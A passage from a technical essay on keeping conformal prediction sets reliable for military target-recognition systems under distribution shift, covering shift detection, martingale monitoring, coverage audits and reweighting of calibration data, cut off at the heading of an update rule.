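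Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their rank correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, where 1 would mean that they had put the tasks in the right order. One reason is that a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones scored above 99.9% on every task, so its scores couldn't distinguish the harmless shifts from the disastrous ones. Eight tasks are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, a supplier who reports the size of a measured shift, small or large, hasn't shown whether coverage will hold.

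Lee proposes a different warning sign, the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input. This share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage across 16 tasks from several fields, but the models were boosted decision trees using tabular data. With neural networks, the correlation on the supply-chain tasks was 0.43 and not statistically significant, so the measure isn't ready for image recognizers. Blanking out the vehicle seems a more promising test of the same weakness, because it shows directly whether a recognizer depends on something that will change.

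### Trials on held-out places and flights

The most useful evidence before deployment comes from calibrating on some places or dates and testing on others. Barber and colleagues give two examples with numerical predictions and a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated on earlier records of Australian electricity transfers and predicted later ones, coverage was 85.2%. Shuffling the same records into random order raised it to 89.9%, so the order in time explained the loss. When they used American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 presidential vote elsewhere, coverage was 74.3%. A developer can run both tests on existing military data by holding out the latest month or an entire site.

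A single successful trial can look more convincing than it is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to estimate how far a fighter's refuelling probe is from the basket trailing behind a tanker. They calibrated on 481 samples from seven simulated flights, with a target coverage of 90%. On one further simulated flight, the predicted regions contained the true position in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%.

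The researchers concede that their data aren't exchangeable, because samples from the same flight depend on one another and the aircraft used a different controller in the test. They cite the general bound of Barber and colleagues but acknowledge that nobody can compute it here. They argue that the distance in that bound should be small, because they calibrated on realistic approaches and picked samples at random to space them out in time.

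This is reasonable as engineering, but the result is weaker evidence than one would expect from 790 samples. If each flight counts as one case, the calibration set has seven cases, while a 90% guarantee for a new flight would need nine, and the test set has only one. Coverage might have been much lower on another flight in rougher air, and the simulation assumed calm air throughout. The result is also about position, so it doesn't show how label sets would behave.

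A small trial in the mission area can detect a large drop in a target recognizer's coverage. Suppose a force identifies 50 separate vehicles there and counts how often the prediction sets omit the true label. At 90% coverage, it should expect about five misses, and it might decide in advance to reject the system if there are ten or more.

| True coverage on the mission | Chance of ten or more misses in 50 |
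|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 70% | 96% |

The trial would almost certainly detect the large loss of coverage that a changed class mix or many unlisted types can cause, but it would usually miss a fall to 85%. The force must not pick the 50 vehicles for being easy to identify, and 50 frames of one vehicle count as one vehicle. A developer could instead use these vehicles to recalibrate, taking the 46th smallest of their scores as the new threshold for 90% coverage, but would then need other vehicles to test it.

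## Monitoring for a mismatch during use

A trial at the start of a mission can't show how well the prediction sets will perform a month later if the weather changes or the enemy brings in new vehicles. A system in use can record images, scores and prediction sets for every object, but measuring coverage also requires true labels, which most objects never receive. Signals that need no labels are quick and easy to collect, but they don't measure coverage.

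### Changes in set size

Average set size is the easiest signal to record, and it should grow when images become harder to recognize, because the recognizer spreads its scores over more labels. In *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024) tested whether set size could be used onboard a satellite to detect that a model no longer matches its calibration. They trained four networks on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten land-use classes, and calibrated APS sets on 3,120 images. They then added artificial sensor noise. The table gives the average number of labels per set at an error rate of 0.10.

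| Network | No noise | Strongest Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.08 | 6.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.74 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Under noise, ResNet50's softmax scores flattened, so its sets needed more labels to reach the threshold. InceptionV3 kept giving nearly all the probability to one label. Set size therefore doesn't reveal a mismatch when the network is overconfident. Such a network's coverage is also likely to drop sharply, because sets with about one label can't contain the true label much more often than the network's top label is correct.

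The study reports set sizes but not coverage, so it doesn't show how much coverage any network lost. ResNet50's larger sets may still have contained the true label often enough to meet the guarantee, in which case an alarm would have interrupted the system unnecessarily. Set size also doesn't always rise with the severity of the noise. Under shot noise, which imitates random variation in the light reaching the sensor, ResNet50's average set size fell from 6.60 labels at the fourth severity level to 5.14 at the fifth.

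Bhattacharjee and Jung recommend choosing an uncertain network such as ResNet50 for monitoring. They also conclude that MobileNetV2 gives a warning at an error rate of 0.10 but not at 0.05 or 0.20. That conclusion seems doubtful because MobileNetV2's published figures at 0.05 and 0.20 are almost identical to InceptionV3's at every noise level, which looks like a copying error. A developer can run the same test on any recognizer before relying on set size. But a pass would apply only to the disturbances tested, and a new vehicle that resembles a listed one may still get a confident single label.

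### Unfamiliar images and empty sets

Conformal p-values can flag single images that look unlike the calibration images. The developer chooses a score $a(x)$ that is higher for less familiar images, such as the distance from the image to its nearest neighbour among the training images, measured in the network's internal features. The p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a(X_i) \ge a(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

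With 199 calibration images, an image less familiar than all of them gets a p-value of 1/200, or 0.005. If the system flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will flag at most 5% of images that are exchangeable with the calibration images. A system that classifies 1,000 objects a day could still raise 50 false flags daily.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, print the comparison in this formula backwards, which would give the least familiar image the highest p-value. But they correctly show that the real false-alarm rate depends on the calibration set and follows a Beta distribution. With 199 calibration images and a 5% limit, its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, add that the p-values of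 different new images are dependent because they share a calibration set. An unlucky calibration set can therefore cause false flags throughout a mission, so ten flags are weaker evidence than ten independent warnings.

An empty prediction set can also mean that an image fits no label well, but as explained earlier, APS produces some empty sets for clear images, so the overall share of empty sets is more informative than any single one. An empty set always misses the true label, so if 30% of sets are empty, coverage is at most 70%. This limit can be calculated without any labels. A developer whose system replaces empty sets with the top label should log them before the replacement.

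A low share of empty sets does not show that the images seen in use match the calibration data. In the EuroSAT study, the share barely changed as noise increased. With the plain score, the five-label recognizer never produces an empty set, however strange the image.

### Comparing recent images with old ones

A monitor can also compare a window of recent images with reference images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested both approaches with search-and-rescue drones in mind. They trained networks on one public collection of aerial scenes and tested them on others. Changing the collection reduced the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, from 98.2% to 84.4%.

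Methods that scored one image at a time took less than four milliseconds but did poorly at separating shifted from ordinary images. They ranked a random shifted image as less familiar than a random ordinary one 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally did better with larger windows, though the Cramér–von Mises test detected this shift consistently even with 16 images.

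The reported delays of milliseconds cover only the detectors' computation, not the much longer time needed to fill the window. If a drone finds one object every 30 seconds, filling a window of 16 objects takes eight minutes, and filling one of 64 takes 32 minutes. The window results give the share of shifted windows that raised an alarm but omit the false-alarm rate on unshifted windows, which a buyer would need.

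Even a reliable alarm that the images have changed doesn't show that coverage has fallen. The shift measures in Lee's supply-chain study likewise failed to predict the loss. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives another example, using a model of personal incomes in California. The average inputs in Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

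In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect harm directly by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. Their monitor raises an alarm when the share of cases with high predicted error rises well above its original level. On four tabular datasets, the second model predicted the size of errors poorly but still identified 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. The limit on false alarms assumes that cases wrongly marked as high-error don't become more common in use. Dust could break this assumption if it makes images look difficult to the second model without affecting the prediction sets. A decoy that looks easy to both models would raise no alarm.

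### A running bet against exchangeability

When true labels arrive one by one, a test martingale can combine them into a single measure of evidence against exchangeability. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes this as gambling against the uniform distribution that p-values should have if the data are exchangeable.

1. When a case's true label becomes known, the monitor computes its nonconformity score. The p-value is the share of all scores so far, including this one, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. The case then joins the comparison group for later cases. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
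2. Before each p-value appears, an imaginary gambler chooses a payoff function $f_t(p)$. It must never be negative, and its average over all values from 0 to 1 must be exactly 1.
3. The gambler starts with a capital of $M_0 = 1$ and stakes all of it each time, so that $M_t = M_{t-1} \times f_t(p_t)$.
4. If the data are exchangeable, the game is fair. The expected capital after the next case equals the present capital, whatever strategy the gambler uses, so a large profit is evidence against exchangeability.

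Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time } t\big) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. The game is fair, so the expected capital can't exceed the initial 1. If the chance of ever reaching 100 is $q$, the expected capital is at least $100q$, so $q$ is at most 1%. This limit holds for the whole life of the system, however often someone checks the capital.

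For a system with 90% coverage, a simple bet multiplies the capital by 2 when the set misses the true label ($p \le 0.10$) and by 8/9 when it doesn't. The average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 8/9 = 1$, as the rules require. Seven misses in a row would multiply the capital by 128 and raise the alarm.

### How long detection takes

If coverage has fallen to 80%, the logarithm of the capital in this bet grows on average by

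$$0.2 \ln 2 + 0.8 \ln \tfrac{8}{9} \approx 0.044$$

per labelled case. Starting from 1, the capital therefore takes roughly $\ln 100 / 0.044$, or 104 cases, to reach 100. At 70% coverage it takes about 37 cases, and at 50% about 16.

These figures assume that the shift is present from the first case. While coverage is still 90%, the gambler tends to lose money. After 500 such cases, the typical capital is about one hundred-millionth of the starting amount, and a fall in coverage to 80% would then take about 517 more cases to detect. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard method's detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the period before the change.

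They solve this by dividing the initial capital among many gamblers, one starting at each case, and raising the alarm when their combined capital reaches 100. A gambler who starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. In their simulations, this raised the alarm up to about 350 times faster. With the same division of capital, the gambler who starts at case 501 would need about 310 cases instead of 517. All these delays are somewhat optimistic, because cases from after the shift join the comparison group and make later high scores look more normal.

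In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a monitoring method on three tabular datasets. With at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, it took an average of about 115 to 190 cases to detect a shift, while an earlier method that tracked the rate of misses directly took about 475 to 813. The researchers chose the sizes of the shifts, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the delays themselves.

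The delay in hours depends on how often labels arrive. If analysts label one case in 100, collecting 104 labels takes 10,400 cases. Cao shows that a system can shorten this by labelling every case once earlier labels look suspicious, but it must still wait for the first such label. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this implies a delay of very roughly $104 + 100 = 204$ cases. Starting the labelling when the images change can avoid most of this wait. In Cao's experiments, however, harmless changes in the inputs then triggered labelling of nearly every case, which would be expensive if each label required a reconnaissance flight.

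Repeated views of the same vehicle can make a martingale raise alarms when nothing harmful has changed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found a similar effect in forecasting. With independent data, two or three of 60 simulated runs raised a false alarm, in line with the 5% limit. When successive forecasts shared most of their outcomes, 58 or 59 of the 60 did. Using only forecasts that didn't overlap brought the false alarm rate back within the limit. For a target recognizer, the equivalent is to use one image per vehicle, since a hundred frames of one misread truck would otherwise be counted as a hundred separate misses.

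Han and colleagues also found that a model that updates itself can adapt to a lasting change in a way that keeps its own monitor from detecting the change. A developer who plans to adjust the threshold during use should therefore also run the monitor on an unchanged copy of the system.

### Separating harmless shifts from harmful ones

A standard martingale tests exchangeability, not coverage, so it can raise an alarm even when a shift makes the task easier. Prinster and colleagues saw this with medical spending data, where the standard martingale crossed its alarm threshold even though coverage rose after the shift. Their system, WATCH, runs two martingales at once. The first uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the second, which uses true labels, starts giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. The second then raises an alarm only if the labelled cases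 don't fit the reweighted data.

| Change in images detected? | Alarm from labelled cases? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The images have changed, but reweighting copes |
| Yes | Yes | The images have changed too much for reweighting |
| No | Yes | The same images now have different labels |

The third case could arise if an enemy started using ordinary civilian trucks as military transport.

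In a test that brightened some of a set of small everyday photographs, the standard martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, when more than half the images were unchanged. WATCH raised one only at the strongest level, when 30% were unchanged. This would spare operators unnecessary alarms, but the diagnosis depends on the martingale that monitors the images. If that martingale fails to detect a new camouflage pattern, the alarm will look like a change in the labels. WATCH also needs true labels, and the absence of an alarm after only five of them is no evidence that coverage is holding.

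### Auditing coverage directly

The most direct check is to take a random sample of recent objects, establish their true labels and count how many sets missed them. The number of cases needed depends on the two coverage rates to be distinguished and on the errors the auditor will accept. Let $p_0$ be the permitted miss rate and $p_1$ the higher rate that the audit should detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of overlooking the higher rate, the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* is

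$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

NIST, the US standards institute, works through the case of 10% against 20%, which here means 90% coverage against 80%:

$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 1.282 \times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 101.3.$$

The auditor therefore needs 102 cases, or 112 after correcting for misses being whole numbers. Detecting a smaller loss of coverage requires far more cases.

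| Coverage to distinguish from 90% | Labelled cases | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 35 |
| 80% | 102 | 112 |
| 85% | 362 | 382 |
| 88% | 2,071 | 2,121 |

With 100 cases, an auditor could raise the alarm at 16 or more misses. A system with 90% coverage would fail this audit 4% of the time, and one with 80% coverage would pass it 13% of the time. These error rates apply only to a single count at the end. An auditor who checks the count after every case and stops at the first bad result will raise more false alarms, so a martingale is better for continuous checking.

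An audit of one class takes longer. If civilian trucks make up 10% of objects, finding 112 of them requires labelling about 1,120 randomly chosen objects, because an object's true class is unknown until someone labels it. Choosing only objects whose prediction sets include "civilian truck" would leave out the trucks whose sets omit that label, which are the failures the audit is meant to detect.

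The calculation is valid only if the sample is random. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which gives a method for bounding a deployed model's error rate, describes uniform sampling as the key condition. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that labelling mainly uncertain cases makes a model look worse than it is. In war, a biased sample may well make the model look better than it is. Vehicles close to friendly troops are easier to verify and probably easier to recognize, so coverage may be higher among them than among distant ones. Wrecks also give reliable labels, but only for vehicles that someone chose to attack.

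If some sampled objects can't be identified, the auditor should report how many and calculate the worst-case coverage. Suppose analysts identify 80 of 100 objects and find that the prediction sets missed eight of them. Coverage among the identified objects is 90%, but if the sets also missed the other 20, coverage across the sample would be only 72%. The analysts should also label each object before seeing its prediction set, because participants in the experiments described earlier took nearly all their answers from the sets they were shown.

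## Reweighting calibration data after a shift

When coverage has fallen, the obvious fix is to recalibrate on labelled images from the mission area, but a force may have very few of these and thousands of unlabelled ones. Weighted conformal prediction uses the unlabelled images to give more weight to the old calibration images that resemble the mission's. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for covariate shift, in which the images change but the relationship between image and label doesn't.

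### The likelihood ratio and the weighted threshold

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of an image $x$ in the calibration data and $q(x)$ its density on the mission. The weight of the image is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

An image that is twice as common on the mission as in the calibration data has a weight of 2. For a new image $x$, each calibration image receives a share of the total weight, and the new image receives the rest:

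$$\pi_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad \pi_{n+1} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the cumulative share of the weight reaches $1-\alpha$. The new image's share is assigned to an infinitely high score, because nobody knows the score of its true label. If all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary threshold.

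Suppose that 19 of the 199 calibration images for the five-label recognizer show smoke, but half the mission images will.

| | Smoky images | Clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the calibration set | 19 | 180 |
| Share of the calibration set | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Share of mission images | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 5.24 | 0.55 |

Nineteen scores were above the ordinary threshold of 0.82. If eight of these belong to smoky images and 11 to clear ones, the sets cover 11 of the 19 smoky images (58%) and 169 of the 180 clear ones (94%). If these rates hold on the mission, coverage there is only 76%.

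For a new smoky image, the total weight is $199 + 5.24 = 204.24$. A 90% target allows 10% of this, or 20.4, to lie above the threshold. The new image takes 5.24, which leaves 15.2 for calibration images, enough for two smoky images but not three. The threshold therefore rises to the third-highest smoky score, provided no more than eight clear images score higher. A new clear image takes only 0.55 of the weight, so its threshold can be a little lower.

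The guarantee is again an average, now over the mission's images, so coverage of smoky images alone could still be below 90%. If smoke accounts for the whole shift and the records show which images are smoky, calibrating smoky and clear images separately seems better. Each group then gets 90% coverage, and we don't need to know how common smoke will be. Weights are more useful for conditions that vary continuously, such as range or viewing angle.

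### Why the weights restore coverage

The proof assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the new case is a separate draw from the mission distribution. It resembles the ordinary ranking argument, except that the cases are no longer equally likely to be the new one.

1. Put the calibration cases and the new case in one pile, and forget which is new. With exchangeable data, each case would be the new one with probability $1/(n+1)$.
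2. After a shift, the probability that case $z_i$ is the new one is proportional to

$$q(z_i)\prod_{j \ne i} p(z_j) = \frac{q(z_i)}{p(z_i)} \prod_{j=1}^{n+1} p(z_j).$$

The last product is the same for every choice of $i$, so only the ratio in front of it matters.

3. Each case is an image with its true label. If the link from image to label is unchanged, the label's part of the ratio cancels:

$$\frac{q(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)} = w(x).$$

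4. The new score is therefore a random draw from the $n+1$ scores with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{n+1}$. Such a draw is at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Treating the unknown score as infinite can only raise the threshold.

In the example, each smoky image in the pile is about 9.5 times as likely as each clear one to be the mission image. Tibshirani and colleagues call data like this "weighted exchangeable". Coverage returns to its intended level for any recognizer if the developer knows the ratio exactly and only the distribution of images has changed. Multiplying every weight by the same constant has no effect, which makes the ratio easier to estimate.

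### How much information remains

Reweighting makes the threshold depend on fewer images. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted images that would be as informative is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of calibration image $i$. For the smoke example this is $199^2/576$, or about 69. Replacing 199 by 69 in the Beta formula raises the standard deviation of coverage from 2.1 to about 3.6 percentage points. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that part of this extra uncertainty is intrinsic to the shift.

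At a strict error rate of $\alpha = 0.02$, the prediction set for a new smoky image contains every label. The new image has $5.24/204.24$, or 2.6%, of the total weight, so the calibration scores can't reach the required 98% and the threshold is infinite. This would happen for half the mission's images. With $m$ smoky calibration images, the new image's share is $1/(2m+1)$, however many clear images there are, so the developer needs at least 25 smoky calibration images for a finite threshold.

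*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how often this happens. It compared 12 methods for predicting numerical ranges on seven engineering datasets, with a 95% target. Only the weighted conformal method could abstain, by returning an unlimited range, the equivalent of a set with every label. The table shows this method's results when the new data overlapped the calibration data but contained more of certain conditions, such as high ship speeds.

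| Quantity predicted | Effective sample size | Cases without an answer | Coverage of the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hull resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Heating load of buildings | 12 | 54% | 94% |
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% |
| Carbon monoxide in city air | 125 | 0% | 97% |
| Wear in ship turbines | 130 | 0% | 94% |
| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% |
| Remaining life of jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% |

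Better estimates of the weights wouldn't have prevented the abstentions. On the six datasets for which Lawal and colleagues could calculate exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. It covered 95% of the cases it answered there, while the unweighted version covered 91% of all cases. In the worst-covered subgroup, coverage was 92% with weighting and 83% without. These comparisons favor the weighted method somewhat, because it skipped many cases that the unweighted version had to answer. A buyer should ask for the effective sample size and the share of sets that contain every label, because neither can be determined from coverage alone.

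### Estimating the weights

The usual way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier to tell mission images from calibration images. This needs no true labels, because the developer knows which collection each image came from. If $c(x)$ is the estimated probability that an image came from the mission, its weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

An image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with 0.2 gets 0.25.

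Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, resampling the data to create a shift. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with estimated weights, against a target of 90%. But the data had only five input variables, and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights, logistic regression, exactly matched the mathematical form of the artificial shift. The other, a random forest, classified about 2% of cases with complete certainty, which would have given them infinite weights, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

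Such certainty is much more likely when images have thousands of pixels. The classifier that Argüello Ron and colleagues trained to separate simulated images from photographs was almost never wrong. Weights from such a classifier would be close to zero for most calibration images, so the few exceptions would determine the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this when the shift begins in a simpler variable. If only the amount of smoke has changed, the developer can estimate the ratio for smoke alone and ignore the pixels. Images with the same amount of smoke must then look the same on the mission as in the calibration set, apart from random variation.

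Developers can also cap very large weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) estimates how much weight the cap removes and raises the target coverage to compensate. However, part of the error remains unknown if the true ratio is outside the family of formulas the developer fits.

When the weights are estimated, coverage is no longer guaranteed to reach its target. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that limits the loss of coverage to the total variation distance between the true mission distribution and the one implied by the estimated weights. If a developer expects smoke in 30% of mission images and it appears in 50%, that distance is 0.20, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%. Overestimating the share of smoky images would be safer than underestimating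 it, as long as those images are the harder ones to classify.

Theory for estimated weights is still developing. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes how much coverage varies in large samples, but only for ratios that follow a formula with a fixed set of parameters. For numerical outcomes, *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) gives each weight a range of possible values and uses the combination that makes the prediction widest. Predictions therefore become less precise as the weights become more uncertain, which seems appropriate when the weights can't be verified.

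### Bounds when the weights are wrong

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, show that errors in the weights matter only if some kinds of image are harder to cover than others. With high probability over the choice of calibration set, their bound is

$$\text{miss rate on the mission} \;\le\; \alpha + \Delta_w \Delta_s + \Delta_{\text{shift}} + \eta_n.$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the average error of the weights, and $\Delta_s$ is half the largest difference in miss rate between kinds of image at any one threshold. $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ measures how much the label's dependence on the image has changed, and $\eta_n$ accounts for random variation in the calibration set. A companion lower bound limits how conservative the method can be.

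In the smoke example, expecting 30% of images to be smoky when 50% are makes $\Delta_w$ equal to 0.40. If the miss rates of smoky and clear images never differ by more than 36 percentage points, the gap at the old threshold, then $\Delta_s$ is 0.18 and the error in the weights lowers coverage by at most 7.2 points, compared with 20 in the simpler bound. A score that makes coverage more even across images therefore also limits the coverage lost to bad weights.

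Lou and Luo's method also guards against an unlucky calibration set. It multiplies the weights by random numbers many times, finds the threshold each time, and chooses a threshold high enough for 95% of these trials. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small clothing pictures with ten labels, after making hard images more common. They wanted the miss rate to exceed 10% for no more than 5% of calibration sets.

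| Method | Calibration sets with a miss rate above 10% | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian method without weights | 100% | 2.66 |
| Weighted threshold with an average guarantee | 45.0% | 3.25 |
| Weighted Bayesian method, estimated weights | 6.5% | 3.40 |
| Weighted Bayesian method, exact weights | 7.0% | 3.37 |

The 45% is consistent with a guarantee of average coverage. For a recognizer that a military force will calibrate only once, the extra 0.15 labels per set seem worth accepting.

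The same experiment shows that bad weights can go undetected. The classifier that estimated the weights originally received the softmax scores and several uncertainty measures calculated from them. When Lou and Luo gave it only the softmax scores, the failure rate rose from 6.5% to 28.0%. The estimated weights had become too equal, so the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the actual sample size and no warning appeared. A large effective sample size can therefore mean either that the shift is mild or that the classifier has failed to detect it.

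They also predicted wealth from satellite images of countries that were absent from the calibration data, which is a natural shift. The failure rate was 1.6%, compared with 29.0% without weights. But only 747 trials passed a check that the old and new images overlapped enough, while nine countries with 200 random splits each would give 1,800. The shift was also mild on average, since the unweighted method missed 8.8% of cases when 10% was allowed. These results therefore provide little evidence about places that look unlike anything in the calibration set.

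### From laboratory samples to an airborne image

Military developers often have to apply clean reference images to a cluttered scene. Bernardini's 2025–26 master's thesis, *Weighted Conformal Classification for Hyperspectral Mineral Mapping*, addressed a similar problem. The calibration data were 126 laboratory measurements of how minerals reflect light at different wavelengths. The image to be classified was an airborne image of a Nevada mining district, with 47,500 pixels and 40 possible labels.

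| At a 95% target | Ordinary sets | Weighted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sets | 22.9% | 0% |
| Sets with one label | 70.6% | 13.9% |
| Average labels per set | 0.84 | 2.53 |

Of the ordinary sets, 22.9% were empty, so they covered at most 77.1% of pixels, far below the target coverage. The weighted sets may have missed the target too, but Bernardini could not measure coverage because the pixels had no labels.

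There are reasons to doubt the result. Each measurement had 187 wavelength bands, too many to estimate a reliable ratio, so Bernardini estimated the weights from a single summary number. The effective sample size was 58, about 46% of the 126 measurements. A pixel covers about 20 by 20 metres of mixed ground, whereas the laboratory samples were fairly pure, so the link between measurement and mineral may have changed as well. The average of 2.53 labels makes the sets look more precise than they are, because one label covering nine minerals appeared in 95% of them.

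In the thesis, weighting changed the sets for 89% of pixels. This is good evidence that weights can greatly change a system's reports, but it isn't evidence that the new sets are correct. A military developer who tries the same approach with test-range images should keep some labelled mission images to check the result.

### New conditions and decoys

Reweighting can only change how much each calibration image counts. If no calibration image shows smoke, $p(x)$ is zero for smoky images and the ratio is infinite. The system should then report every label, to show the operator that it has no basis for narrowing the list.

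Lawal and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using cases entirely outside the range of the calibration data, such as concrete older than any sample in it. The method abstained on 98% of cases on average. For concrete, it answered 3% of cases and covered the true value in only 67% of those. An estimated ratio is finite even where the true ratio is infinite, so a target with a new kind of camouflage could receive an ordinary weight and a small set that omits the correct label.

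A change in the relationship between images and labels is harder to detect. Suppose an opponent deploys inflatable tanks that look exactly like real ones to the sensor, and their correct label is "other". Their images resemble calibration images of tanks, so the weights don't reveal the change. The system would keep reporting {tank}, which omits the correct label. Lou and Luo note that every measure based on unlabelled images can look normal here, and that only true labels can reveal the problem.

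Even a change in smoke may not be a pure covariate shift. If the calibration smoke came from burning fields but the enemy now uses smoke to hide tanks, a blurred shape in smoke is more likely to be a tank than before. The same image then has different label probabilities. The weights correct for the amount of smoke but not for this change.

Coverage can hold even when the link between inputs and outcomes changes, though the theory doesn't guarantee it. Lawal and colleagues also tested the method on jet engines with a new type of fault and on air sensors in their first winter. It gave prediction sets for 63% of the engine cases, and 97% of those sets contained the true value. For the air sensors, the figures were 32% and 95%.

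### Weights for a new mix of classes

If civilian trucks become more common but look the same, the correct weights depend on the label:

$$w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the shares of class $y$ in the calibration data and on the mission. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that these weights restore coverage when the developer knows them exactly. A rise in civilian trucks from 10% to 50% gives them a weight of 5 and all other vehicles a weight of 0.56. The new object's label is unknown, so the system tries each candidate label with its own weight, and the threshold can differ between labels.

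Image-based weights would be wrong here because they assume that the probability of each label given the image hasn't changed. On a road with more civilian trucks, the same blurred image is more likely to show one.

Class weights are easier to estimate, because the developer needs only one number per class. Suppose a recognizer labels 80% of civilian trucks correctly and mislabels 10% of other vehicles as civilian trucks. If it labels 45% of mission objects as civilian trucks, their true share $q$ satisfies $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.45$, so $q$ is 50%. The calculation fails if the recognizer can't tell the classes apart, or if the mission includes types missing from the calibration data.

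With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas can guarantee the target coverage only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Class-conditional calibration guarantees its target coverage for any mix of classes and any sample size without weights, but it usually gives larger sets. It seems the safer choice for civilian classes with enough calibration images. Class weights are more useful when many labels have only a few images each.

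### Fixed weights for gradual drift

Sometimes a developer knows only that conditions are changing slowly, as with the drifting thermal camera. Barber and colleagues then recommend weights that depend on the age of an image and not on its content, such as

$$w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$$

for some $\rho$ below 1, with a weight of 1 for the new image. With $\rho = 0.99$, an image from 69 cases ago counts about half as much as a new one.

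Suppose the cases are independent and the total variation distance between an old case and the present grows by 0.0001 with each new case. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration images, the general bound described earlier limits the loss of coverage to 10 percentage points. With $\rho = 0.99$, it limits the loss to 2 points.

Lowering $\rho$ discounts older images faster but reduces the effective sample size. At $\rho = 0.99$, the effective sample size can't exceed 199, and the new image receives at least 1% of the total weight. At $\rho = 0.9$, the new image receives slightly more than 10%, so every 90% prediction set contains every label. Nobody can measure the drift precisely enough to calculate the best value of $\rho$ in advance.

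Fixed weights are safer than estimated ones if the data turn out to be exchangeable, because coverage still meets the target, whereas wrongly estimated image weights can break a guarantee that would have held without them. However, fixed weights can't adjust to sudden smoke, and they help only if the calibration set includes recent images with true labels. If the newest labelled image is six months old, it may not resemble current battlefield conditions, however heavily it is weighted.

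## Updating the threshold as outcomes arrive

Unlike reweighting, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs no estimate of how the images have changed, only true labels. Each time a label arrives, the system enlarges its future prediction sets if the last set missed that label and shrinks them slightly if the set contained it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proved that the average miss rate then approaches the target for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not.

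### The update rule

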